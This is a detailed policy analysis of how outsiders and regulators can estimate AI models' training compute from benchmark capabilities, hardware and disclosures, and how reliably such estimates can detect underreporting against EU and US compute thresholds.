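The checker could instead use a harder benchmark, on which the target scores near the middle, but most of the reference models would then score close to zero, leaving few points for locating the steep part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this problem makes their method overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. In a compute estimate, the same error would place the middle of the curve at too much compute, so the estimate for the target would be too high.

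### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Combining many benchmarks reduces the damage from any one of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, places models on a single scale even if they took different tests. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI assigns each model an ability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. It estimates all of these jointly from the benchmark scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, the range where benchmarks separate models best.

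Even in that range, some benchmarks are more informative than others. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. But raising a model's score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. Near a score of 50 percent, an error of two percentage points changes the ability estimate by 0.4 ECI points on ARC-AGI and by 1 point on WeirdML.

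The index isn't based on any assumed relationship between capability and compute, so a checker has to estimate that relationship separately. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come mostly from compute. On average, capability rose by the equivalent of about 9.2 ECI points for each tenfold increase in compute.

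That slope is uncertain. The three generations give values from about 6.6 to 11 points. A model that scores ten points above an equally efficient reference model would have used 8 times as much compute under the highest value and 33 times as much under the lowest.

Uncertainty in the scores adds a smaller error. Epoch AI puts Llama 3.1 405B at 129.0, with a 90 percent interval from 124.7 to 130.8. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the ends of that interval differ by a factor of 4.6.

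### Old reference models

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has fallen about sixfold a year. A checker who compares a new model with year-old ones will therefore overstate its compute by a factor of about six. The factor is 2.4 for six-month-old reference models and 36 for two-year-old ones.

The checker can correct for this by dividing the estimate by six for each year of age, but the rate of efficiency improvement is very uncertain. It ranges from none to fiftyfold a year, depending on which Llama generation the slope comes from. Over one year, the corrected estimate would still be about eight times too high if the true rate is fifty, and six times too low if efficiency didn't improve.

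MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated still faster algorithmic progress, at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, compared with about three times a year in older work. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that the result depends heavily on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for poor efficiency, so later models could match them with much less compute.

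That is a fair objection to the figure as a measure of how fast the most efficient developers improve. But Meta disclosed the compute for Llama 3.1 405B, so it's the kind of model that ends up in a reference set, and a checker who relies on it needs the faster rate.

The problem may have grown in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on held-out code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain some of the speedup. To the extent that better methods explain it, corrections based on earlier years are too small.

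Newer reference models would help, but leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Compute data is much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The reference set is therefore least likely to include the models most like a closed frontier model.

### Reinforcement learning

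After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. This can greatly raise benchmark scores without changing the quality of the pretrained model.

Writing for Anthropic, Kaplan (2026) made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, using data from OpenAI and Anthropic. He compared each model's pretraining loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The figures below are for OpenAI's models and come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on Kaplan's post.

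| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss but differ by 15.5 index points. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, a checker would conclude that o1 took 48 times as much compute as GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues' scores for the two models imply a factor of 21. Anthropic's index isn't identical to the public one, though the two agree within about two points on GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

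The error is smaller than these factors because all four laws count reinforcement learning as training. If reinforcement learning doubled o1's total compute, the estimate would be about 10 to 24 times too high. OpenAI hasn't published the real figure.

DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3, and reported that this stage took about a twentieth of the chip time used for V3. The public ECI rose from 133.1 for V3 to 139.7 for R1, which would normally suggest five times as much compute. Reinforcement learning therefore made the compute estimate for R1 about five times too high.

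Estimating compute from capabilities can also rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower pretraining loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on Anthropic's index. A checker who ranked the two by score would conclude that o3 used much more training compute than GPT-4.5, which may be backward.

The effect accumulates over several generations of models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all the progress came after pretraining. The loss data are only a rough guide because they come from a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Over the same period, the public ECI rose by 27 points. A checker who attributed that whole rise to compute would estimate that GPT-5.2 used about 900 times as much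 training compute as GPT-4.

A checker can reduce this error by giving more weight to skills that developers have trained for less heavily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures of capability around the time reasoning models arrived, but found no speedup on WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The evidence is thin because it includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

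The checker should also compare models in the same mode. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. That version scores 144.8 and the other scores 139.0. This gap would suggest a fourfold difference in compute, but the two versions have the same number of parameters.

### Distillation

A model distilled from another, usually larger model gains abilities that took a lot of compute to develop, but most of that compute went into training the parent model. Because the European rule doesn't count that training, a distilled model can have high scores and a low legal compute total even if no one misreports anything.

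Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated the rate of efficiency growth, because these models also benefit from the compute used to train their teacher models, which would distort the relationship they wanted to measure. A checker can't always exclude them, since a developer may not disclose that it distilled a model. Distillation is common among smaller models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the decline in the cost of running models to the distillation of frontier models into "mini" versions.

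There is no good general measurement of how much distillation distorts compute estimates, but Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a sense of the scale. Microsoft trained this 14-billion-parameter model on about 10 trillion tokens, including a lot of synthetic text written by larger models. The 6ND formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the compute used to generate that text. Phi-4's ECI is 131.0, slightly above that of Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 45 times as much compute.

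Meta released its model five months earlier, which at sixfold a year explains a factor of about 2 and leaves a factor of about 20. Some of that must come from causes other than distillation, such as careful selection of the training text and the apparent inefficiency of Meta's model, so 20 is closer to an upper bound on the effect of distillation in this case than an estimate of it.

### How the errors combine

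Old reference models, reinforcement learning and distillation all tend to make the estimate too high, so the errors they cause cancel out much less than errors in the parameter and token counts do.

The checker can't just multiply the three factors either, because they overlap. Every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 is a reasoning model, so their sixfold rate already includes some of the gains from reinforcement learning. A checker who corrected fully for both the sixfold rate and reinforcement learning would count those gains twice.

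Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, shows how large the total error can be. It has 3 billion active parameters and an ECI of 145.0, which is 16 points above Llama 3.1 405B. With Llama as the reference, the estimate from capabilities is 56 times Llama's training compute, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This is more than 2,000 times what the 6ND formula gives, which is only 9 × 10^23 FLOP even if Alibaba trained the model on 50 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, but including it would close only a small part of the gap unless it took hundreds of times as much compute as pretraining.

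Efficiency growth of sixfold a year over 21 months accounts for a factor of about 22, which leaves a factor of roughly 100. Outsiders can't tell how much of the remainder comes from reinforcement learning, distillation or faster-than-average progress.

A closer reference model gives a very different result. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has the same total and active parameter counts as Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B and an ECI of 144.0. The one-point difference suggests that Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B took 1.3 times as much compute, which is believable. The method can work when the checker knows the training compute of a recent model that the same developer made in much the same way. An authority might be able to demand that figure, but other outsiders usually can't get it.

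### Does high capability prove high compute?

A checker could argue more simply, without using the curves, that a model this capable must have taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, whatever the developer reports. If this argument worked, capability would give a lower bound on compute, which is what an authority needs to show that a model is over a threshold.

The argument works only if reaching the model's score takes more than 10^25 FLOP even at the best efficiency that any developer could have achieved by the time the model was trained. A fitted curve can't show this, because it describes how much compute the reference models typically needed. A developer that needed far less may still have reported its compute truthfully.

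The checker also cannot establish the minimum compute needed for a score by looking at the most efficient model whose training compute is known. Someone else may have reached the same score with less. Each new disclosure could lower the known minimum, and no number of disclosures can rule out a still lower one.

Suppose the most efficient known model with an ECI of 150 took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and a new model reaches the same score six months later. If the compute needed for a given score falls sixfold a year, the new model would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. If it falls fiftyfold a year, the new model would need about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the threshold. Both rates are within Ho and colleagues' range, and neither accounts for a developer that is ahead of the rest or that used distillation.

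Much of what determines efficiency is also hidden. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European threshold, and they warn that data quality may matter less for large models. Still, neither a model's weights nor its API reveals its training data, and leading developers treat their data and methods as trade secrets.

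According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models fall below that figure.

The argument does work against extreme claims. If a developer reported 10^21 FLOP for a model that matched the best on the market, an authority could reasonably refuse to believe it. If the reported figure were within about a factor of ten of what similar models took, a high score would only justify asking questions. The developer might answer with evidence of distillation, better data or a new training method. An honest developer that trained more efficiently than its competitors would face the same questions, so treating a high score as proof of underreporting would produce false alarms against the most innovative companies.

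### Does weak performance prove low compute?

The converse argument is that a model with poor scores can't have taken much compute, so it must be under the threshold. A developer might use this argument to defend a low compute figure it has reported, or an authority might use it to decide which models to ignore.

Estimating training compute from capabilities assumes a limit on how inefficiently a developer can use compute. Any such limit would have to be loose. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B, released three weeks apart in September 2023, have ECI scores of 111.7 and 111.8, although Falcon has about 25 times as many parameters. They would have used similar amounts of training compute only if Mistral AI had trained its model on about 25 times as many tokens.

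Specialization can have an even larger effect. DeepSeek Coder 33B and Yi-34B came out on the same day in November 2023 and are almost the same size. Yi-34B, a general-purpose model, scores 117.0, while DeepSeek Coder, trained mostly on code, scores 95.6. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap implies that Yi-34B used more than 200 times as much compute. The developers' reported token counts, about 3 trillion for Yi and 2 trillion for DeepSeek Coder, imply that it used only about 1.5 times as much.

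Outsiders can't establish how inefficient a developer might be, because unsuccessful training runs seldom become public. A low score may also understate the model's ability, because scores depend on the prompt, the tools the model can use and how long it can reason, and a checker may not know which settings produce the model's best results.

A developer could even make its model score badly on purpose. Kaplan argues that this would be costly because customers pay for capability, so the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about the score, and an auditor could catch the lie. That argument is reasonable for a company's main commercial model, but it doesn't apply to a model the company keeps for its own use. A company could sell access to a small model while using a much larger one internally, and the small model's scores would be no evidence about the larger training run.

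## How outside estimates compare with disclosed figures

The error ranges so far come mostly from tests on open models, or from calculating how wrong each assumption could be. A harder test is to compare an estimate made while the true figure was secret with what the developer later disclosed. Few such comparisons are possible, because the developers whose models are hardest to estimate also tend to disclose the least. In December 2026 Anthropic made a partial comparison possible by disclosing an upper limit on the training compute of most of its recent models.

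### Epoch AI's confidence classes

Epoch AI labels the estimates in its database Confident, Likely or Speculative. Each label stands for a 90 percent range, so about nine in ten estimates with that label should be within the stated factor of the true value. The last column of the table gives the factor within which half of them should fall, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

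| Class | 90 percent range, either way | Typical evidence | Half of estimates within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer reported the compute, or enough about hardware and training time that the estimator has to guess only utilization | Factor of 1.6 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | There is a further gap, such as an unknown number format | Factor of 2.6 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | The estimator has only plausible ranges for hardware and training time | Factor of 4.1 |

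Guessing the utilization adds little uncertainty to the estimate for OpenAI's image model iGPT-L. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days of training on Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent utilization and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Assuming 50 percent would give 1.35 × 10^22, or 1.7 times as much. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported using one V100 for one week but didn't report the precision of the arithmetic, which could change the total by a factor of four. GPT-4 is in the Speculative class because Epoch AI had to work out the hardware and training time from secondhand reports.

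The label is based on the least certain of the training compute, parameter and dataset size figures, so the compute figure for a Speculative entry may be more certain than the label indicates.

Epoch AI assigns the classes by judging which parts of an estimate are uncertain and by how much. The ranges therefore reflect the estimators' own judgment of their accuracy, not error rates measured on past estimates. To measure those rates, someone would have to collect estimates made before a disclosure and count how often the disclosed figure fell within the estimated range. Ten disclosures wouldn't quite be enough to distinguish well-calibrated ranges from overconfident ones. An estimator whose ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time would have a 7 percent chance of missing three or more times out of ten, while one whose ranges contain it only 70 percent of the time would have a 62 percent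 chance. Developers that disclose also differ from those that don't, so a good score on their models might not carry over to models whose compute is undisclosed.

Even a perfectly calibrated range can be too wide to show whether a model crossed a threshold. The range for a Speculative estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP is about 6.5 × 10^23 to 6.2 × 10^26, which extends from well below the European threshold to well above the American one.

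### Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models, as 机器之心 reported. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took much less. Kaplan also wrote in his post that most of the year's models were under that figure, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

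The statement gives no total for any model and does not identify the exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, could well be over 10^26.

It also doesn't explain how Anthropic counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites a follow-up in which McCandlish says that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. But Anthropic might have left out the compute it used to generate private synthetic data, which the European rule counts. Adding it could raise the total by a factor of 1.67, as in the earlier example of discarded samples. A model at 7 × 10^25 FLOP by Anthropic's count would then be at about 1.2 × 10^26 by the Commission's. Anthropic's figure could also be as little as half of what the Commission's rule gives if Anthropic counted two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation.

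Also, an upper limit can show that an estimate was too high but not that it was too low. If an outsider had estimated 10^25 FLOP for a model that actually used 5 × 10^25, Anthropic's statement would not have revealed the error. The main evidence that outsiders usually overestimate is therefore McCandlish's own remark. He is in a position to know, but he was giving a general impression, not comparing specific estimates with actual figures. His remark also supports Anthropic's case for lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP.

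Outsiders may guess too high because many of them start from the number of chips a company has and assume that a typical share goes into its largest training run. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that much compute goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a company doubled its chips and used nearly all of the new ones for experiments, an outsider who assumed a fixed share would overestimate the next training run by a factor of almost two.

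### How one analyst revised his estimate

Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The day after the disclosure, he explained in a reply to backslashN which assumptions he would change.

His earlier estimate started from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He assumed that Anthropic trained in FP8, an 8-bit number format in which an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second as in the 16-bit format BF16. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips would take about three months to perform 3 × 10^26 operations. He also assumed that Anthropic divided its compute efficiently between parameters and data, at 120 training tokens per active parameter. That gives 650 billion active parameters and 78 trillion tokens. He then compared the cost of running such a model with Anthropic's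 prices and estimates of its profit margin. The figures were consistent if the chips that served users ran at 60 to 70 percent utilization.

To fit under the new limit, Nesov considered a training run with a quarter of the compute. At the same number of tokens per parameter, the model would have half as many active parameters, or about 325 billion. But a model half the size costs about half as much to run, so the profit margin would be too high unless utilization was also much lower, at about 30 percent. He thought it more likely that several of his assumptions were each somewhat wrong.

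| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | FP8 | BF16 |
| Training hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens, from the two rows above | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilization when serving users | 60 to 70 percent | About 40 percent |
| Training compute, from 6ND | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

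Half as many chips at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations, which agrees with the result from parameters and tokens. The agreement doesn't confirm either figure, because Nesov chose the model's size to suit the amount of compute.

The change in utilization doesn't affect the training total, because it applies only to the chips that serve users. Its purpose is to keep the smaller model consistent with Anthropic's prices. The cost of processing an input token is proportional to the number of active parameters divided by utilization. That ratio is almost the same for 650 billion parameters at 60 percent, 450 billion at 40 percent and 325 billion at 30 percent. Nesov therefore couldn't have determined from prices and margins which model was right, even though the first implies about four times as much training compute as the other two.

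Most of the revision comes from the number of tokens. Disclosures by the developers of open models suggest a middle value of about 22 trillion tokens. With that figure and his original 650 billion parameters, Nesov would have estimated 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under Anthropic's limit even without his other changes. One case can't show that relying on disclosures is generally the better method, but it is a reason to be wary of very high token counts based on a theory of efficient training rather than on any developer's disclosure.

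Nesov's revised figure is still a guess, because Anthropic didn't say that the Opus 4 models were under 10^26 FLOP. He inferred that versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably were, and possibly Opus 5.0. He also lowered his estimate only about as far as the limit required. The new figure covers the initial training alone, so it leaves at most 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP under the limit for reinforcement learning and any continued pretraining, which he thinks Anthropic probably does. If the true total was 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the original estimate was ten times too high and the new one is still 2.4 times too high.

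A fourfold error would be well within the uncertainty Epoch AI assigns to estimates in its Likely class. An estimate of 3 × 10^26 in that class has a range from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27, which includes the revised figure. The same error could be serious for an authority, because if the revised figure is right, the original estimate put the model at three times the American threshold when it was actually below it.

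### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and estimates that were close or too low

Anthropic had already corrected an outsider in the same direction in March 2025. It told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Mollick reported this in a note added to an article, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

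The cost allows a rough estimate of the model's training compute. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilization, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Reasonable changes to the cost, hourly price and utilization give a range of about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was therefore probably over the European threshold, though the cost doesn't prove it. If the middle estimate is right, an outsider who estimated 10^26 was too high by a factor of 4.6. A model trained with four times as much compute would still be under 10^26, so what Anthropic told Mollick about future models is compatible with its 2026 statement.

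An outsider could make this mistake with Anthropic's newly published data. 机器之心 reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pretraining loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Assuming 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, an outsider would estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 14 times as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the older model took 10^25 FLOP, the newer one would have taken 1.4 × 10^26, which Anthropic's correction rules out.

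Other estimates have come very close, but they were of quantities that outsiders could measure or calculate rather than assume. Carlini and colleagues, for example, measured the model widths exactly. Epoch AI calculates that the original transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models build on, had 210 million parameters, and its inventors reported 213 million. Neither example involved guessing the number of training tokens.

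Estimates can also be much too low. For example, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter underestimates Qwen3-32B's training compute by a factor of about 55. That estimate was calculated after the disclosure, not published as a forecast, but a checker who relied on the rule would have made the same error. Whether an estimate is too high or too low therefore depends a good deal on the method. McCandlish's remark is about outsiders' guesses at Anthropic's models, so an authority shouldn't assume that estimates of every developer's compute are too high.

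### Scatter and shared bias

If several people estimate the same model's compute, their errors have two parts. Scatter is the part that differs between estimates, and shared bias is the part common to all of them, for instance because everyone assumed the same number format. Averaging reduces scatter, because high and low guesses cancel, but has no effect on shared bias.

With errors in orders of magnitude, the typical error of an average is

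error = √(b² + s²/k)

where b is the shared bias, s is the typical scatter of a single estimate and k is the number of estimates. The average here is the geometric mean, which treats a factor of two too high and a factor of two too low as equal. Suppose the scatter is half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2. The table compares the case of no shared bias with a bias of 0.6, which makes every estimate about four times too high.

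| Number of estimates | Typical error, no shared bias | Typical error, shared bias of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 3.2 | Factor of 6.0 |
| 4 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 4.5 |
| 25 | Factor of 1.3 | Factor of 4.1 |

If the estimates share a bias, 25 of them are only slightly better than four. They would also agree closely, so anyone who judged their accuracy by that agreement would be far too confident.

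Published estimates of frontier models probably share a good deal of bias, because the people making them read the same reports about chip supply and often each other's work. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP to train. The analysis notes that this is roughly what Epoch AI's long-term trend in training compute predicts. Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict the guess, since Mythos may be one of the exceptions. But the agreement with the trend supports the guess less than it seems to, because Epoch AI's database contains estimates too, and if outsiders have overestimated the largest models for years, the trend is also too high.

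Nesov's revision shows how one wrong assumption can affect a whole set of estimates. He had expected a frontier model of 2027 to use 6 × 10^27 FLOP in initial training. After Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models, he lowered his estimate for the run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This was the same fourfold cut as for Opus 4, although Anthropic had disclosed nothing about the new run's size.

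The revision hardly changed the ratio between his two estimates, which put the 2027 model at 20 times the size of Opus 4 before and about 20 times after. A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor cancels when a checker divides one estimate by another. The checker's estimate of how many times more compute a new model took than an older one can therefore be fairly accurate even when both totals are wrong. If the checker also knows the true figure for the older model, multiplying it by the ratio gives a total for the new model without the shared bias.

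The EU's AI Office could correct outside estimates for bias, because providers of the largest models have to notify it. It could apply one estimation method to every model for which it holds a well-documented figure, average the ratio of estimate to documented figure, and divide later estimates by that average. The correction would be most reliable for new models from the same developer, because a change in training practices can reverse the bias. A method that assumes 120 tokens per active parameter overestimates compute for a developer that uses 60 and underestimates it for one that uses 1,000 to train a small model.

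## How much underreporting a check can detect

An authority with an estimate of a model's training compute must still decide whether the estimate is high enough to act on. It can work this out from the error ranges Epoch AI gives for its estimates, which are factors of 3, 10 and 31 either way, once it has chosen how often it will tolerate flagging a truthful developer.

### From error ranges to detection probabilities

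Assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with no bias in either direction. In a bell curve, 90 percent of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. A 90 percent range of a factor k either way therefore has a standard deviation of

σ = log₁₀(k) / 1.645

For factors of 3, 10 and 31, σ is 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91 orders of magnitude.

A check is most likely to flag an honest developer by mistake when the developer's model is exactly at the threshold but not over it. If the authority accepts a 5 percent chance of flagging such a developer, it should flag a model only when the estimate is more than k times the threshold, because 5 percent of estimates fall above the top of a 90 percent range. For a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the estimate has to exceed 3 × 10^25, 10^26 or 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, depending on the error range.

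If a model's true compute is m times the threshold, the probability of a flag is

P = Φ((log₁₀(m) − log₁₀(k)) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For a model at twice the threshold and an error factor of 3, z is (0.301 − 0.477) / 0.29, or −0.61, and the probability is 27 percent.

| True compute, as a multiple of the threshold | Error factor of 3 | Error factor of 10 | Error factor of 31 |
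|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (false alarm) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 27% | 13% | 9% |
| 3 | 50% | 19% | 13% |
| 5 | 78% | 31% | 19% |
| 10 | 96% | 50% | 29% |
| 31 | Over 99% | 79% | 50% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 95% | 71% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

Detection reaches 50 percent at k times the threshold and 95 percent at k² times, which is 9, 100 and about 1,000 times for the three values of k. These two results hold for any error distribution, bell curve or not, in which half the estimates are too high and 5 percent fall outside each end of the range. The other figures in the table depend on the shape of the curve.

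The same table gives the probability of detecting underreporting if the authority replaces the threshold with the highest true figure that the developer's report allows. In Europe that is 1.3 times the reported figure, because the Commission allows a 30 percent margin. The margin makes detection a little harder. If a developer reports a tenth of its true compute, the probability of a flag is 92, 43 or 25 percent, compared with 96, 50 or 29 percent without the margin.

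### Which multiples a developer could reach

The table has rows for models at 100 and 1,000 times the threshold, but nobody may be able to train a model that large. These are the amounts of training compute at which detection reaches 95 percent:

| Error factor | Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Threshold of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 10 | 10^27 | 10^28 |
| 31 | About 10^28 | About 10^29 |

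The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure for it of nearly 10^27 FLOP.

The capacity of the largest data centers sets a rough ceiling on the compute in a training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, or about 70 in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so 70 such runs would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Lee expected Colossus 2 in Tennessee to have more than double Fairwater's capacity by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described it in November as the world's largest AI data center.

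A developer with all of Colossus 2 could therefore perform about 3 × 10^27 operations in three months. Reaching 10^28 would take about ten months, and 10^29 more than eight years. These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, and a developer could go faster by using 8-bit arithmetic or several sites. Still, nobody is likely to have trained a model with 10^28 FLOP by December 2026, and 10^29 is not yet feasible.

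For the European threshold, a check with an error factor of 3 is useful against models that several companies can train. With an error factor of 10, it is reliable only against a model about as large as the largest known one, and with an error factor of 31, it isn't reliable against any existing model.

The American threshold of 10^26 is harder to enforce this way. With an error factor of 10, GPT-6 Astra, at close to ten times the threshold, would have about a 50 percent chance of being flagged. Grok 4, at five times the threshold, would have a 31 percent chance. If xAI had said nothing about Grok 4's size, an authority relying on such an estimate would probably not have flagged it.

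This will improve as models grow. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, if the largest model in 2026 used 10^27 FLOP, the largest in early 2028 would use 10^28. But this growth helps only with the largest models, and most models over a threshold are not far over it.

### How many models are close to each threshold

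In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it believed had used at least 10^25 FLOP. It had compute figures for 25 of them:

- 14 were at no more than three times the threshold;
- 9 were between three and ten times;
- 2 were above ten times, namely Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4.

If those 25 figures were exactly right, the detection formula would give an expected 11 flags with an error factor of 3, five with a factor of 10 and about four with a factor of 31. Even with a factor of 3, the check would miss more than half of the models over the European threshold. But the figures are estimates, and the eight models without figures include some of the most recent, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may be further over the threshold.

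Epoch AI also named 22 models that it thought were below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though it could not confidently rule out that they were above it. There were about two such models for every three over the threshold. Honest developers of these models are the most exposed to a false alarm.

Forecasts suggest that the crowding will continue. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) gave median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP, 24 above 10^26 and 2 above 10^27. Subtracting these medians gives a rough estimate that about 53 of the 77 models above the European threshold of 10^25 will be within a factor of ten of it, as will 22 of the 24 above the American threshold of 10^26. They expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

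Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count a base model and everything built on it as one model, so a regulator that counts each released version separately could have more to check.

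Both forecasts for 10^26 now look high. Only a handful of models were above that figure in July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it. The forecasts had to start from outside estimates of past models' compute, so they would be too high if those estimates were. There may still be just as many hard cases, because a model whose estimate drops from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 7 × 10^25 crosses the American threshold but remains within a factor of three of it.

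### How bias changes the false-alarm rate

The 5 percent false-alarm rate assumes that estimates are too high as often as they are too low. If a method tends to overestimate, as outside estimates of Anthropic's models apparently did, the rate can be much higher. The table gives the chance of flagging an honest developer whose training compute is exactly at the threshold. The case where estimates are three times too high is only an illustration, but a checker would get estimates roughly six times too high by comparing a new model with year-old reference models.

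| Error factor | No bias | Three times too high | Six times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 50% | 85% |
| 10 | 5% | 19% | 36% |
| 31 | 5% | 13% | 22% |

Bias matters most for the narrowest range, where the bar is only three times the threshold, so a threefold bias uses up the entire safety margin. A method with small scatter and an unnoticed bias therefore puts honest developers at more risk than you would expect from its range.

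Vladimir Nesov's estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4.x models show how this could happen. His original guess, described in his reply to backslashN, was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is exactly the bar for a check of the American threshold with an error factor of 3. He later revised it to about 7 × 10^25. If the revised figure is right, an authority that trusted the original guess to within a factor of three would have been on the verge of flagging a developer that was under the threshold.

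Upward bias also raises the detection rate. With an error factor of 10, an authority whose estimates are three times too high would catch a model at ten times the threshold 78 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. But it could get the same detection rate by lowering its bar by a factor of three, and it would then know what false-alarm rate it had chosen.

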